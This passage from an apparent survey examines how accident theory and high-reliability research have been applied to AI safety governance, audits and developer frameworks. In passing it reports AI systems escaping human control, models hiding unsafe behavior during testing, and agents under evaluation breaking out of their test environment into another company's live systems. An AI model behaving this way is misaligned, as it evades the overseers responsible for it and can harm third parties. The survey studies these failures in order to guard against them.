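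The Aegis crews can be compared with the Army's Patriot crews of 2003, who according to Maas approved mistaken requests to fire out of habit. Both systems had people who could have refused, so the presence of a human does not explain much, and training and habits might explain more. But it is impossible to say how much the new practices achieved without accident figures for Aegis ships before and after the change, which Dietterich does not give, and without knowing how often each system's crews faced ambiguous targets. The Vincennes belonged to the same navy whose carriers the Berkeley group admired at about that time. The reliability of flight decks evidently did not extend to every other ship, which fits Roberts's concession that her group had studied subunits and not the Navy as a whole.

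### Inevitable accidents and avoidable catastrophes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument in this sample. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, wrote it for a general audience. They sort the risks into four groups: malicious use, competition between developers, AI systems that escape human control, and "organizational risks", meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organizations that develop it.

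They begin the discussion of organizations with disasters that happened under little competitive pressure: the loss of Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. They write that accidents are "inevitable" even without rivals or malicious actors, and cite Perrow for the view that accidents are normal in complex systems. Like Dietterich, they do not mention coupling here.

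Most of these examples don't fit the claim. Perrow counted Challenger and Chernobyl as avoidable. The anthrax leak, which Hendrycks and colleagues trace to a procedural failure and poor maintenance, sounds avoidable too. Only Three Mile Island is a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The others better fit the second half of the argument, because good management might have prevented the disasters that bad management caused.

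Challenger is also an awkward example of an accident without pressure. The authors say the space race had largely faded by 1986, but they later blame a culture at NASA that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. NASA had deadlines despite little competition, and an AI company with no rivals might have them too.

They also argue that AI should be harder to run safely than a reactor, because engineers understand reactors in theory and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. They describe a code cleanup at OpenAI in which researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write uplifting text. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight instead, and nobody stopped it. In their account, this was a single error that nobody was monitoring for, which makes it closer to what Perrow called a component failure.

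Their other reasons are that new abilities can appear in training without warning and that flaws can stay hidden for years, as the dangers of asbestos and thalidomide did. The program KataGo played Go far better than people until researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. These reasons support long testing and slow release, which the authors recommend because of them, but none involves small failures that combine.

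They say that accidents will happen, so organizations should concentrate on stopping them from growing into catastrophes, and that some organizations manage to. They state without qualification that organizations with a strong safety culture "can successfully avoid catastrophes". Where they first say that some organizations avoid catastrophes, they cite Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 article "Working in Practice But Not in Theory" and Dietterich's note, which contains no data on accident rates.

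These proposals also treat safety culture and high reliability as nearly the same thing. But a company can claim a good culture much more easily than it can provide the constant training and heavy redundancy of an aircraft carrier.

Accidents can consistently be called inevitable and catastrophes avoidable. Perrow made the same distinction, but he attributed the difference to outside conditions such as the wind. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on the organization itself stopping the accident from spreading, which Perrow thought people could not count on doing in a complex and tightly coupled system. The distinction therefore shifts the disagreement from preventing accidents to containing them, without settling it.

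Containment would also have to be very good. Suppose a developer has ten serious accidents a year and contains 99.9% of them. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year, or about 40% over 50 years. Staff could work there for decades, see hundreds of successful recoveries, and reasonably believe they had solved the problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that an AI system leaked to the public would be nearly impossible to get back, because anyone can copy it. A practiced emergency team is useful when an AI agent misbehaves on the company's own computers and somebody can still cut it off, but much less useful after a leak. Companies therefore have to rely almost entirely on preventing leaks.

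The paper combines safeguards using the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defense is a slice with holes and harm gets through only when the holes line up. The layers include safety culture, information security, software that detects anomalies, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If three layers each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, only one problem in a thousand gets through. But if something disables all the layers at once on one occasion in a hundred, about 11 in a thousand get through.

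A bad safety culture is likely to weaken several defenses at once. Managers who have stopped caring about safety will probably also cut the red team's budget and ignore the alarms. Counting culture as one defense among several therefore understates how much the others depend on it. The paper warns in passing about correlated failures, but it recommends both redundancy and loose coupling without mentioning Sagan's objection to redundancy.

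Their practical proposals include:

- a requirement that companies give positive evidence of safety before they start training a system;
- outside red teams, and release in stages;
- plans for responding to incidents;
- a chief risk officer, and an internal audit team that reports to the board;
- safety work for at least 30% of research scientists.

They attribute only the response plans to high-reliability organizations. They take risk officers from finance and medicine, and describe red teaming as common across industries. They use the high-reliability research mainly to persuade readers that organization matters, and draw most of their measures from elsewhere. Some of these measures are also quite restrictive. A company might not be able to start training a system if it first had to show that the system was safe.

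One part of their ideal future conflicts with the principles they recommend. They imagine AI companies with very few small failures and take this as a sign of a culture strong enough to prevent them, but people in high-reliability organizations are supposed to distrust a low failure count. An AI company that wants to look safe could keep its count low by not reporting near misses.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that high-reliability practices "could help" AI developers but are "not a panacea", because AI brings new risks that go beyond them. They acknowledge this limit on applying the practices to AI, but no limits in the evidence for the practices themselves. They also never tell readers that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree, so someone new to the subject would take their theories for parts of one settled body of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues are sometimes too confident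 about details as well. They report as fact that the US Air Force once set its missile launch codes to eight zeros, but the article they cite has the Air Force's denial as its headline.

### Using both schools at once

Critch and Krueger turn to accident research when asking how several companies or governments might jointly oversee powerful AI. They say they lack a satisfying theory of when joint oversight works, so they look to history. They draw lessons about failure from Perrow and about success from the high-reliability studies. Their list of successes has grown since the Berkeley project and includes electricity providers and a large California fire department as well as aircraft carriers and nuclear reactors.

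Arranged like this, the two literatures don't seem to conflict, but researchers chose to study the successful organizations because they had succeeded, as Roberts concedes. Unsuccessful organizations may have had the same habits. Critch and Krueger don't raise this problem.

Two of their best ideas resemble accident theory, though they don't cite it and may well have reached both independently. They warn that institutions that depend on one another may fail together, and that their operations may become entangled in ways nobody expected. These risks are close to tight coupling and interactive complexity, but they arise in the overseers rather than the technology. They also suggest giving every member of a diverse oversight committee the authority to start shutting a system down, much as every sailor on the flight deck can halt flight operations.

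Williams and Yampolskiy try to join the theories properly. They introduce normal accidents with a passage from La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley project, who valued this kind of analysis as an answer to decision-makers' unrealistic assumptions about the systems they direct. They then adopt an explanation from Shrivastava and colleagues, in which each theory describes a different period in an organization's life:

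1. At first the organization is highly reliable. People work closely together, follow the procedures and understand the system well enough to manage it.
2. Nothing goes wrong for a long time, and staff find quicker ways to do their jobs. What they do gradually departs from the written procedure. Teams that once worked in step now work separately.
3. An emergency or a special mission suddenly requires them to work in step again. They are no longer prepared for it, the system becomes too complex for them to follow, and a normal accident results.

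This account would explain how an organization could be a model of safety for years and then have a disaster. But Williams and Yampolskiy add that high-reliability theorists would say such an accident happened only because the organization had stopped being highly reliable. By that reasoning, no accident can count against the theory. The claim that high-reliability organizations avoid disasters becomes true by definition, and it can't help a company find out whether it is safe today.

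Their advice also mostly drops the combination. The user rates an AI system's coupling and complexity, then reads the risk of a system accident from a table based on Perrow's chart. If the risk is medium or higher, the user should look for ways to reduce complexity around the AI and add centralized control. Other rules call for backup systems that don't use AI, and for an ethics committee if outsiders could suffer significant harm. Apart from some staff education, little of this comes from high-reliability theory. They don't mention studying near misses or letting the people closest to a problem decide.

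The rule about central control also conflicts with their own summary of Perrow, in which centralization reduces complexity but increases coupling. An organization that followed the rule might lower one risk factor and raise the other.

They try the method on a robot vacuum cleaner and rate it medium risk, with a worst case of about $200 in damage. A footnote reports that after they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. That was more harm than they had thought possible. If people can underestimate the worst case for a vacuum cleaner, they should expect to do so for more powerful systems.

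Williams and Yampolskiy mostly state both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory as fact, and argue for conditions on how people deploy AI. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they tell readers that the two theories appear to conflict, but they treat the conflict as resolved. They acknowledge no limits on applying the theories to AI, and say that rules adapted from nuclear and industrial safety also work for mostly digital systems, such as social media bots and email filters.

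### Whether anyone tested the advice

These writers did not all come to the high-reliability research independently. Critch and Krueger cite Dietterich, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues. Conversations with Critch led Raymond Arnold, a writer on the forum LessWrong, to look into the subject. Their agreement that the research is useful for AI is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached that view separately.

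Arnold asks whether the advice works. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), which he calls rough notes from a shallow dive of about ten hours, he summarizes Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*. He notes that the book prescribes many cultural changes, but "it doesn't say 'we tried these interventions and it worked.'" He did find a report that serious safety events had fallen to zero over nine years at hospitals that adopted the principles, which encouraged him, though he didn't quite believe it.

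His main doubt about the transfer is that AI researchers may not get feedback as quickly. Air traffic controllers and hospital staff do roughly the same job repeatedly with the same goal, and if they make a mistake, an accident is likely to follow soon, so they can quickly find out whether a new habit helps. AI researchers are trying to build something that doesn't exist yet, and a mistake in training might not show for a long time. The objection is stronger for research than for running an AI service that millions of people use every day, where many faults show up quickly.

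Arnold also assesses each piece of the advice. He expects that tracking failures, auditing current practices and resisting oversimplification would carry over. Concentrating on operations instead of strategy suits a crew landing aircraft, but he doubts that it suits a research company. He also worries about deference to expertise, because the people who know most about designing AI may not be in the habit of asking how it could go badly wrong. Letting them decide could therefore make things worse. Aviation has had a related problem, with junior crew sometimes too timid to correct a mistake by the captain, who is often both the most senior and the most experienced person in the cockpit.

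He suspects that people who design new aircraft or work with dangerous pathogens would be better models for AI companies than people who operate existing machines, though at the time he hadn't found good sources on either kind of work. His suspicion seems right, because the Berkeley group watched crews run equipment that others had already designed and tested.

In a later review of the post, Arnold writes that he spent a couple of months trying to learn why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't putting more emphasis on high reliability, but the effort petered out. In another post, he had also used the hospital results as a very rough guide to the least time such a culture change might take. If nine years is roughly right, the change would be slow by the standards of AI. A company that started in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would finish in 2026.

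The more recent *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies high-reliability principles to research itself. Navaie argues that people who study how to keep AI systems compatible with human values need a stricter standard of proof than other AI researchers, because a single rare failure could be catastrophic. He proposes a code of eight principles under which researchers would, among other things, release their data and methods, have independent teams try to break their results, and keep a register of what they don't know.

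Navaie compares several of these to the high-reliability principles. For example, preoccupation with failure resembles his rule that skeptics should attack every important safety claim, and reluctance to simplify resembles his register of unknowns. He also cites Perrow, mentions both complexity and coupling, and says only that such systems "tend toward" unexpected failures, which is more careful than calling accidents inevitable. But he states as fact that high-reliability organizations consistently avoid catastrophe, and doesn't mention the dispute between the schools. The comparison adds little support to his code, because he builds it mainly from open science, safety engineering, risk analysis and the philosophy of science.

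Navaie is more explicit than most about the limits of applying high-reliability methods to AI. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He uses this figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have no comparable accident records, no well-defined list of ways a system can fail, and no system that stays the same long enough to measure. An AI model may also hide unsafe behavior during testing, a problem that engineers in older high-reliability fields have mostly not faced.

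Navaie also asks for evidence about his own proposal. In a pilot study, he checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share could still be as high as 28%. He then scored eight influential papers against the code. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83% of the scores. He concludes that people can use the scoring system, but that the code is "not a validated intervention". To test it, he wants a journal, funder or laboratory to apply the code to one group of projects and compare the results with a control group. None of the writers discussed here cites a similar trial of high-reliability principles at an AI company.

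Navaie doesn't expect companies to adopt the code on their own, either. A company that pays for hostile checks of its safety claims while its competitors don't will lose time and money to them. He compares this to other coordination problems and looks to journals, funders and regulators to impose the requirements on everyone at once.

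## The argument that organizations drift and need outside oversight

Navaie's worry, that a company paying for hostile checks will fall behind rivals that don't, leads to a third argument. Its proponents agree that good organization matters, but they don't expect it to last. Safety work takes time and money every day, and usually nothing visible happens when people do a little less of it. Standards slip in small steps that each look reasonable, so the people taking those steps have trouble noticing the decline. Somebody outside the company, with no stake in its deadlines, therefore has to check.

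This argument holds only if drift is common among AI developers and outside checkers resist it better than insiders do. The second condition is harder to meet, because regulators and auditors are organizations that can drift too. The argument does not depend on Perrow's claim that some accidents are unavoidable.

### Barkett and colleagues on drift

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) present the fullest version of this argument in this sample. They argue that the way AI companies are organized may push them toward failure, regardless of what their systems can do. They rely mainly on Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance, and believe they are the first to apply the research on it to frontier AI at any length.

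Like Vaughan, they stress that an organization can drift without anyone acting in bad faith, and they contrast this with what they call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. Punishing rule-breakers does little to prevent this kind of failure, because people are mostly following the rules, and a company could complete every safety process it has and still drift.

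Drawing on Vaughan and on Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who writes about how competitive pressure pushes organizations toward the edge of safe operation, they name four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure.* Deadlines and costs make safety work look like friction, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- *False assurance from prior success.* People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
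- *Structural secrecy.* Division of labor and layers of management keep warnings from the people who could act on them, though nobody is hiding anything.
- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Regulators and the companies they regulate grow used to working together, and the regulators stop checking for themselves.

Barkett and colleagues call the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid", which is slightly too strong. Before Challenger's last flight, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record rules out an extremely dangerous shuttle, but if every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a one in twenty chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The successes were evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than they must have felt. A record of safe AI releases is even weaker evidence about the next model, because that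 model is a different and more capable system.

They illustrate the mechanisms with three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The first is Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor for the booster rockets, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and they feared the cold would make the rockets' O-ring seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had grown used to eroded seals after years of safe returns, and the launch had already been delayed several times. By that night, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that flying was unsafe.

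Barkett and colleagues emphasize structural secrecy in their account of Three Mile Island. For years, staff had handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report, so what they knew never reached anyone with the authority to act on it. Barkett and colleagues call this reading complementary to Perrow's, but the two fit together less well than they suggest. Perrow's standard case is an accident in which nobody has done anything seriously wrong. If unreported workarounds made this accident possible, better reporting might have prevented it, and Perrow would lose his main example. His own count of the failures leaves some room for both views, because three of the four had happened before and somebody could have treated them as a warning, but the combination was new.

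The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019. Airbus had announced a competing aircraft, and Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new airplane. The engines changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor gave wrong data and the pilots could not override the software in time. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

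All three cases are failures, whereas Roberts concedes the opposite problem in research on reliable organizations. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". However, they write that in all three cases people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled, while their own account of Three Mile Island describes problems that staff never formally reported. They also credit Perrow with the view that *catastrophic* failure is inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, but he claimed only that accidents are inevitable.

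### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at work in the companies that train frontier models:

| Mechanism | Main historical case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Competition among a few companies, and rivalry between the United States and China |
| False assurance | Challenger | Good benchmark scores and uneventful releases that people treat as proof of safety |
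| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety teams whose findings may not reach, or may not change, decisions about release |
| Erosion of oversight | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence for these entries varies in strength. The claim about production pressure is that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. The works cited for this are a 2014 book on superintelligence, a 2016 model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of such races and a 2025 paper on collaboration between AI companies. The first three can explain why someone might expect the burden of proof to shift, but they came out too early to report that it has. The public departures of safety researchers are better evidence on structural secrecy, since some who left complained that products came before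 safety. But people who resign in protest may not see their company as their colleagues do.

Barkett and colleagues describe erosion of oversight as perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms, but in the same paragraph they call the governance of AI "embryonic". The FAA lost its independence over decades of working with Boeing. AI developers have never had an equivalent regulator, so there has been little oversight to erode. The conflict of interest that Barkett and colleagues describe is real, but it has existed from the start.

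The term "deviance" raises the same difficulty, because a practice can deviate only from a norm. Barkett and colleagues partly recognize this when they write that AI practices which would look deviant against a mature standard "simply become the standard". If so, AI may be in more danger from standards that stay low than from high standards that slip. Outside bodies would then have the bigger job of writing standards as well as defending them.

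One recent event fits their account better. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. False assurance grows when nothing goes wrong, so if a company lacked only a warning, it now has one. But warnings may arrive faster than people can deal with them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Nobody can treat each of those as a possible catastrophe. According to Barkett and colleagues, the operators at Three Mile Island had the same excuse, and their workarounds became routine as a result.

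### Two readings of Challenger

Hendrycks and colleagues list the Challenger accident among disasters that happened under little competitive pressure, whereas Barkett and colleagues use it to show the effects of schedule pressure. The two papers hardly disagree about the facts, since Hendrycks and colleagues also blame NASA's hurry to launch, and Barkett and colleagues don't mention a competitor in their account.

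The Challenger and 737 MAX accidents have different implications for AI. If NASA put itself under dangerous pressure without a rival, an agreement that ended the race between AI companies might still leave them under plenty of pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion. Barkett and colleagues define production pressure in AI as competition between companies and between countries. The 737 MAX supports that definition because Boeing was responding to Airbus, but Challenger does not. The 737 MAX therefore gives more reason than Challenger to hope that a truce among AI companies would make them safer.

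*Unsafe at any AUC*, the 2026 paper by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors on lessons from past disasters, offers a third reading. It lists Challenger under poor risk perception, because people scattered across NASA and its contractors knew about the danger but nobody put the knowledge together. It lists Boeing under incentives. In discussing dissent, the paper also points out that the Challenger engineers were free to object but had no power to stop the launch. Perrow classified the Challenger accident under avoidable mistakes.

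So writers have taken at least four lessons from one launch, and each has some support. Investigators of a famous disaster record so much that people can find some support for almost any theory of organizations. To tell which cause mattered most, researchers would need comparisons, such as launches that NASA postponed despite schedule pressure, or agencies under similar pressure whose engineers got their way. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Barkett and colleagues make such comparisons, so Challenger illustrates their arguments but adds little evidence for them.

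### Whether revisions follow safety news or competitors

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove companies are drifting, because the full evidence of drift exists only after a disaster. They point to signs consistent with drift, including staff departures and repeated changes to safety policies, but say these would look the same if companies were learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

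Barkett and colleagues admit three further weaknesses. First, an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but in an AI system it is often unclear what counts as an anomaly. Second, people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness won't help while the structure stays the same, but concede that this is easier to say than to show. Third, they treat companies and governments as if the same forces acted on both. The first two weaknesses limit how well the theory transfers to AI, while the point about evidence that arrives too late applies to the theory in any industry. They admit more than most writers in the sample, but these admissions fit poorly with their conclusion that all four mechanisms are "observable in AI development today".

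The most useful idea from Barkett and colleagues is a test of whether an AI company is learning or drifting, based on how it revises its published safety policies. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let it adjust to competitors should become more entrenched. Researchers could code each revision and compare its date with a timeline of product releases and safety incidents. Barkett and colleagues suggest adding public testimony from former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, to the timeline. They have not run the test.

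The dates alone may be weak evidence that competitors influenced the revisions. Suppose a company has revised its policy eight times, and competitors release a major model in half of all months. If the revisions had nothing to do with competitors, about four would still fall in a month with a release. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if seven or eight did, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. If competitors released a major model in nine months out of ten, all eight revisions would coincide with a release 43% of the time by chance, and the test would be nearly useless. Researchers would then have to rely mostly on the content of the revisions.

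The content of a policy change is also an ambiguous sign of drift. A company might relax a threshold because it learned that the threshold was badly set. It might also tighten its written policy while its staff pay less attention to it. Even a competitor's release can count as safety information, since it reveals what the technology can do.

A company's stated reasons can help show why it changed a safety commitment. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense given the speed of AI and what competitors were doing. By Barkett and colleagues' test, this counts toward drift, because the company was responding to competitors. But in normalization of deviance, people don't notice that they have lowered a standard, whereas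 Anthropic announced the change and explained it. A company that knowingly lowers a standard because its rivals won't match it is closer to the calculating managers whom Barkett and colleagues set aside. So the test might separate learning from competitive pressure, but it can't separate unnoticed drift from a deliberate choice. A frank outsider might correct unnoticed drift, but a company that has deliberately lowered its standard because of competitors needs them bound by the same rule.

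### Who would do the checking

Barkett and colleagues first propose changes inside the company. Safety staff should report to someone other than the managers trying to release the model, and those managers should not be able to overrule a decision to delay. Anyone who objects on safety grounds should get a written answer. Before each release, the company should imagine that the release has gone badly wrong and write down the decisions that could have led to that outcome. Release should also come in stages, with positive evidence of safety required before each new stage. A company that advances by default and stops only when somebody proves harm repeats the reversal at NASA.

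They don't think this is enough, because Boeing's safety processes identified the problems but were overridden. They want outside evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on the developer. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. They also propose an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, like aviation's.

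The Board is a sensible choice for avoiding what happened to the FAA, because it doesn't certify aircraft and so has no earlier approval to defend. But it mainly acts after something has gone wrong, and Barkett and colleagues fear an AI failure so large that nobody could learn from it. Near-miss reports might partly address this if companies reported honestly.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside experts would examine confidential information about a developer's models, computing hardware and decision-making, and judge the company as a whole. The paper warned in January 2026 that an audit of the public product could miss something riskier inside the company. The Hugging Face incident six months later involved agents that were still under evaluation. MacCarthy and Beier draw the same lesson from the incident and call for legal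 measures to make the development process itself safe.

The plan has four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, at a cost of very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The second level takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes internal records and interviews across several departments. Drift produces a gap between a company's documents and what its staff actually do. Brundage and colleagues say the lowest level can't detect such a gap, but the second can in the areas auditors examine. They recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

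Under the proposal, auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. If an auditor compares each year only with the one before, the auditor's standards could drift along with the company's, because every annual change would look small. Comparing each year with the first as well would help guard against this and take little extra work.

Accident theory plays a small part in all this, mostly in an appendix on lessons from other industries. The sources behind the main claims there are of very different kinds:

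| Claim | Source they cite |
|---|---|
| Safety emerges from interactions within a whole system | The books by Perrow and Vaughan, a paper on machine learning, and a book on California's energy crisis |
| Safety cultures emphasize independent verification, monitoring and learning from near misses | A NASA web page |
| Safety cultures progress from "pathological" to "generative" | A risk consultancy's web page |
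| Human error and rule-breaking contributed to Chernobyl | A web page of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body |
| Boeing had too much power to certify its own aircraft | A congressional investigation |

They attribute the progression of safety cultures to "safety engineering research," but trace it only to a consultancy. Because they advise auditors to look for the better kind of culture, a company could be graded on this scale. Oddly, they also cite Perrow right before describing a belief in safety engineering that catastrophic accidents are "often anticipatable and avoidable" with enough attention to process. Perrow would have agreed about most accidents, but his book is about those that can't be anticipated or avoided.

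Their case depends more on aviation and finance than on accident theory, so none of this damages it much. Their strongest evidence is the congressional report on Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people. According to their summary, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the plane's parts itself. Among its employees who acted for the FAA, 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

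Brundage and colleagues state the lessons from safety research as fact and use them to argue for outside oversight. They admit that other industries do not solve the distinctive problems of auditing frontier AI, but in that discussion they don't mention the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability school. They also acknowledge that auditing can fail. Auditors missed enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and they blame this on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position. Under the plan, auditors at the lower levels would have to disclose their financial ties, and at the second level they would also have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Somebody other than the company would have to pay them only from the third level up. Barkett and colleagues, who cite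 the plan several times, would require outside payment from the start.

### Culture as something to install

An outside auditor needs something to inspect, and companies can produce it without becoming safer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and his co-authors repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture makes some actions possible but doesn't perform them. A good culture lets a junior pilot overrule a captain, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the airline has already accepted that such decisions will sometimes lose it money.

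Proponents apply this argument to several popular remedies. Experiments on team decisions found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues think the dissent isn't genuine. Documentation helps only if people use it to make decisions, and otherwise it can become an expensive formality. A risk department isn't enough either. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk staff ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

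Kroll and his co-authors take their positive example from the software industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often have an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure for a given period. Once a service has used it up, the engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this awkward and requires a written review afterward. Kroll and his co-authors argue that this works because leaders commit themselves before they know which launch they will have to delay. An AI company could similarly set release thresholds in advance, but enforcing them would be harder. An outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company money, while a dangerous ability in a model may go unnoticed at first and cost the company nothing. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they conclude, the commitment has to come from outside,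 for instance through regulation.

The paper draws on every theory in this survey and treats some of them with unusual care. It claims only that systems with unreliable components can "sometimes" achieve strong safety performance, and it notes that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about whether extra controls help. It also acknowledges that a period without accidents doesn't prove that a safety measure worked, although an accident proves that one failed. To resolve the dispute over controls, the paper adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. It leaves open whether her methods will work for AI, whose behavior comes from training rather than a written procedure.

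They are less careful with Perrow. They cite him for the idea that failure is normal, but they open by calling it a "common misconception" that disasters like Three Mile Island come from unforeseeable interactions in complex systems. Perrow's own explanation of the accident is close to this. They also reject talk of hypothetical future AI as a distraction, so they would probably object to some of the ways other writers in this sample use the same theories.

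Their warning about rituals applies directly to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes more transparency and documentation of how frontier developers manage risk. Like Barkett and colleagues, the paper starts from the premise that competition leads companies to neglect safety. It states this as fact and cites recent writing on AI in support. It adds that outsiders can hardly judge companies' own safety claims while development is so opaque, and that better documentation could both raise safety and cut costs. Disclosure would certainly help an auditor, but without one, a company could satisfy the requirement simply by producing a lot of documents. And if documentation saved money as well as improving safety, companies should not need so much persuading to adopt it.

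### Companies that police one another

Writers who doubt both self-regulation and government expertise sometimes suggest that AI companies should watch each other. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" because a reckless firm puts pressure on the rest to follow, and a single disaster could discredit them all. He still considers government regulation essential, but thinks the more immediate question is whether the companies can act on their own. He says they should learn from the nuclear industry.

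Outside oversight has a precedent in American nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The teams include staff from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room, and the institute keeps most of its findings confidential so that people will speak frankly. The utilities had a strong motive to accept inspection, because an accident at one company could set back the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues use Three Mile Island as an example of this.

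Bhardwaj draws more on an institution from the nuclear industry than on a theory of accidents. A caption to the article states as fact that the industry "managed to self-regulate", which omits federal regulation. The utilities already answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could fine them or shut their plants, and they continued to do so. Most of them also had regional monopolies at the time, so an inspector from another utility was not a competitor. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another would see a direct rival's secrets. If the findings were confidential, the public would also have little way to tell strict inspectors from lenient ones.

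Thomas proposes a stronger version, in which the industry would write binding safety rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do. Some companies have moved in this direction. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who also modeled his proposal on a financial regulator.

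The agreement that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, is weaker. President Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) lists independent external auditing among the commitments, while Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) says the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Both say that nobody can enforce it, and Görgen adds that no public authority would receive the reports. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Nuclear utilities already had a federal regulator when they began inspecting one another.

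## What AI developers' own safety frameworks say

The companies that might one day inspect one another already publish rules for themselves. A developer safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Six large developers have published one:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026.
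- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 15, 2025. On May 28, 2026, the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February 2026.
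- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version, which the company announced on April 8 in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).
- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from June 30, 2026.

### The vocabulary of accident research

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main policies are the two compared in detail here, hardly use the language of accident research in them. A search of both documents gives this result:

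| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow or "normal accident" | None | None |
| "High reliability" | None | None |
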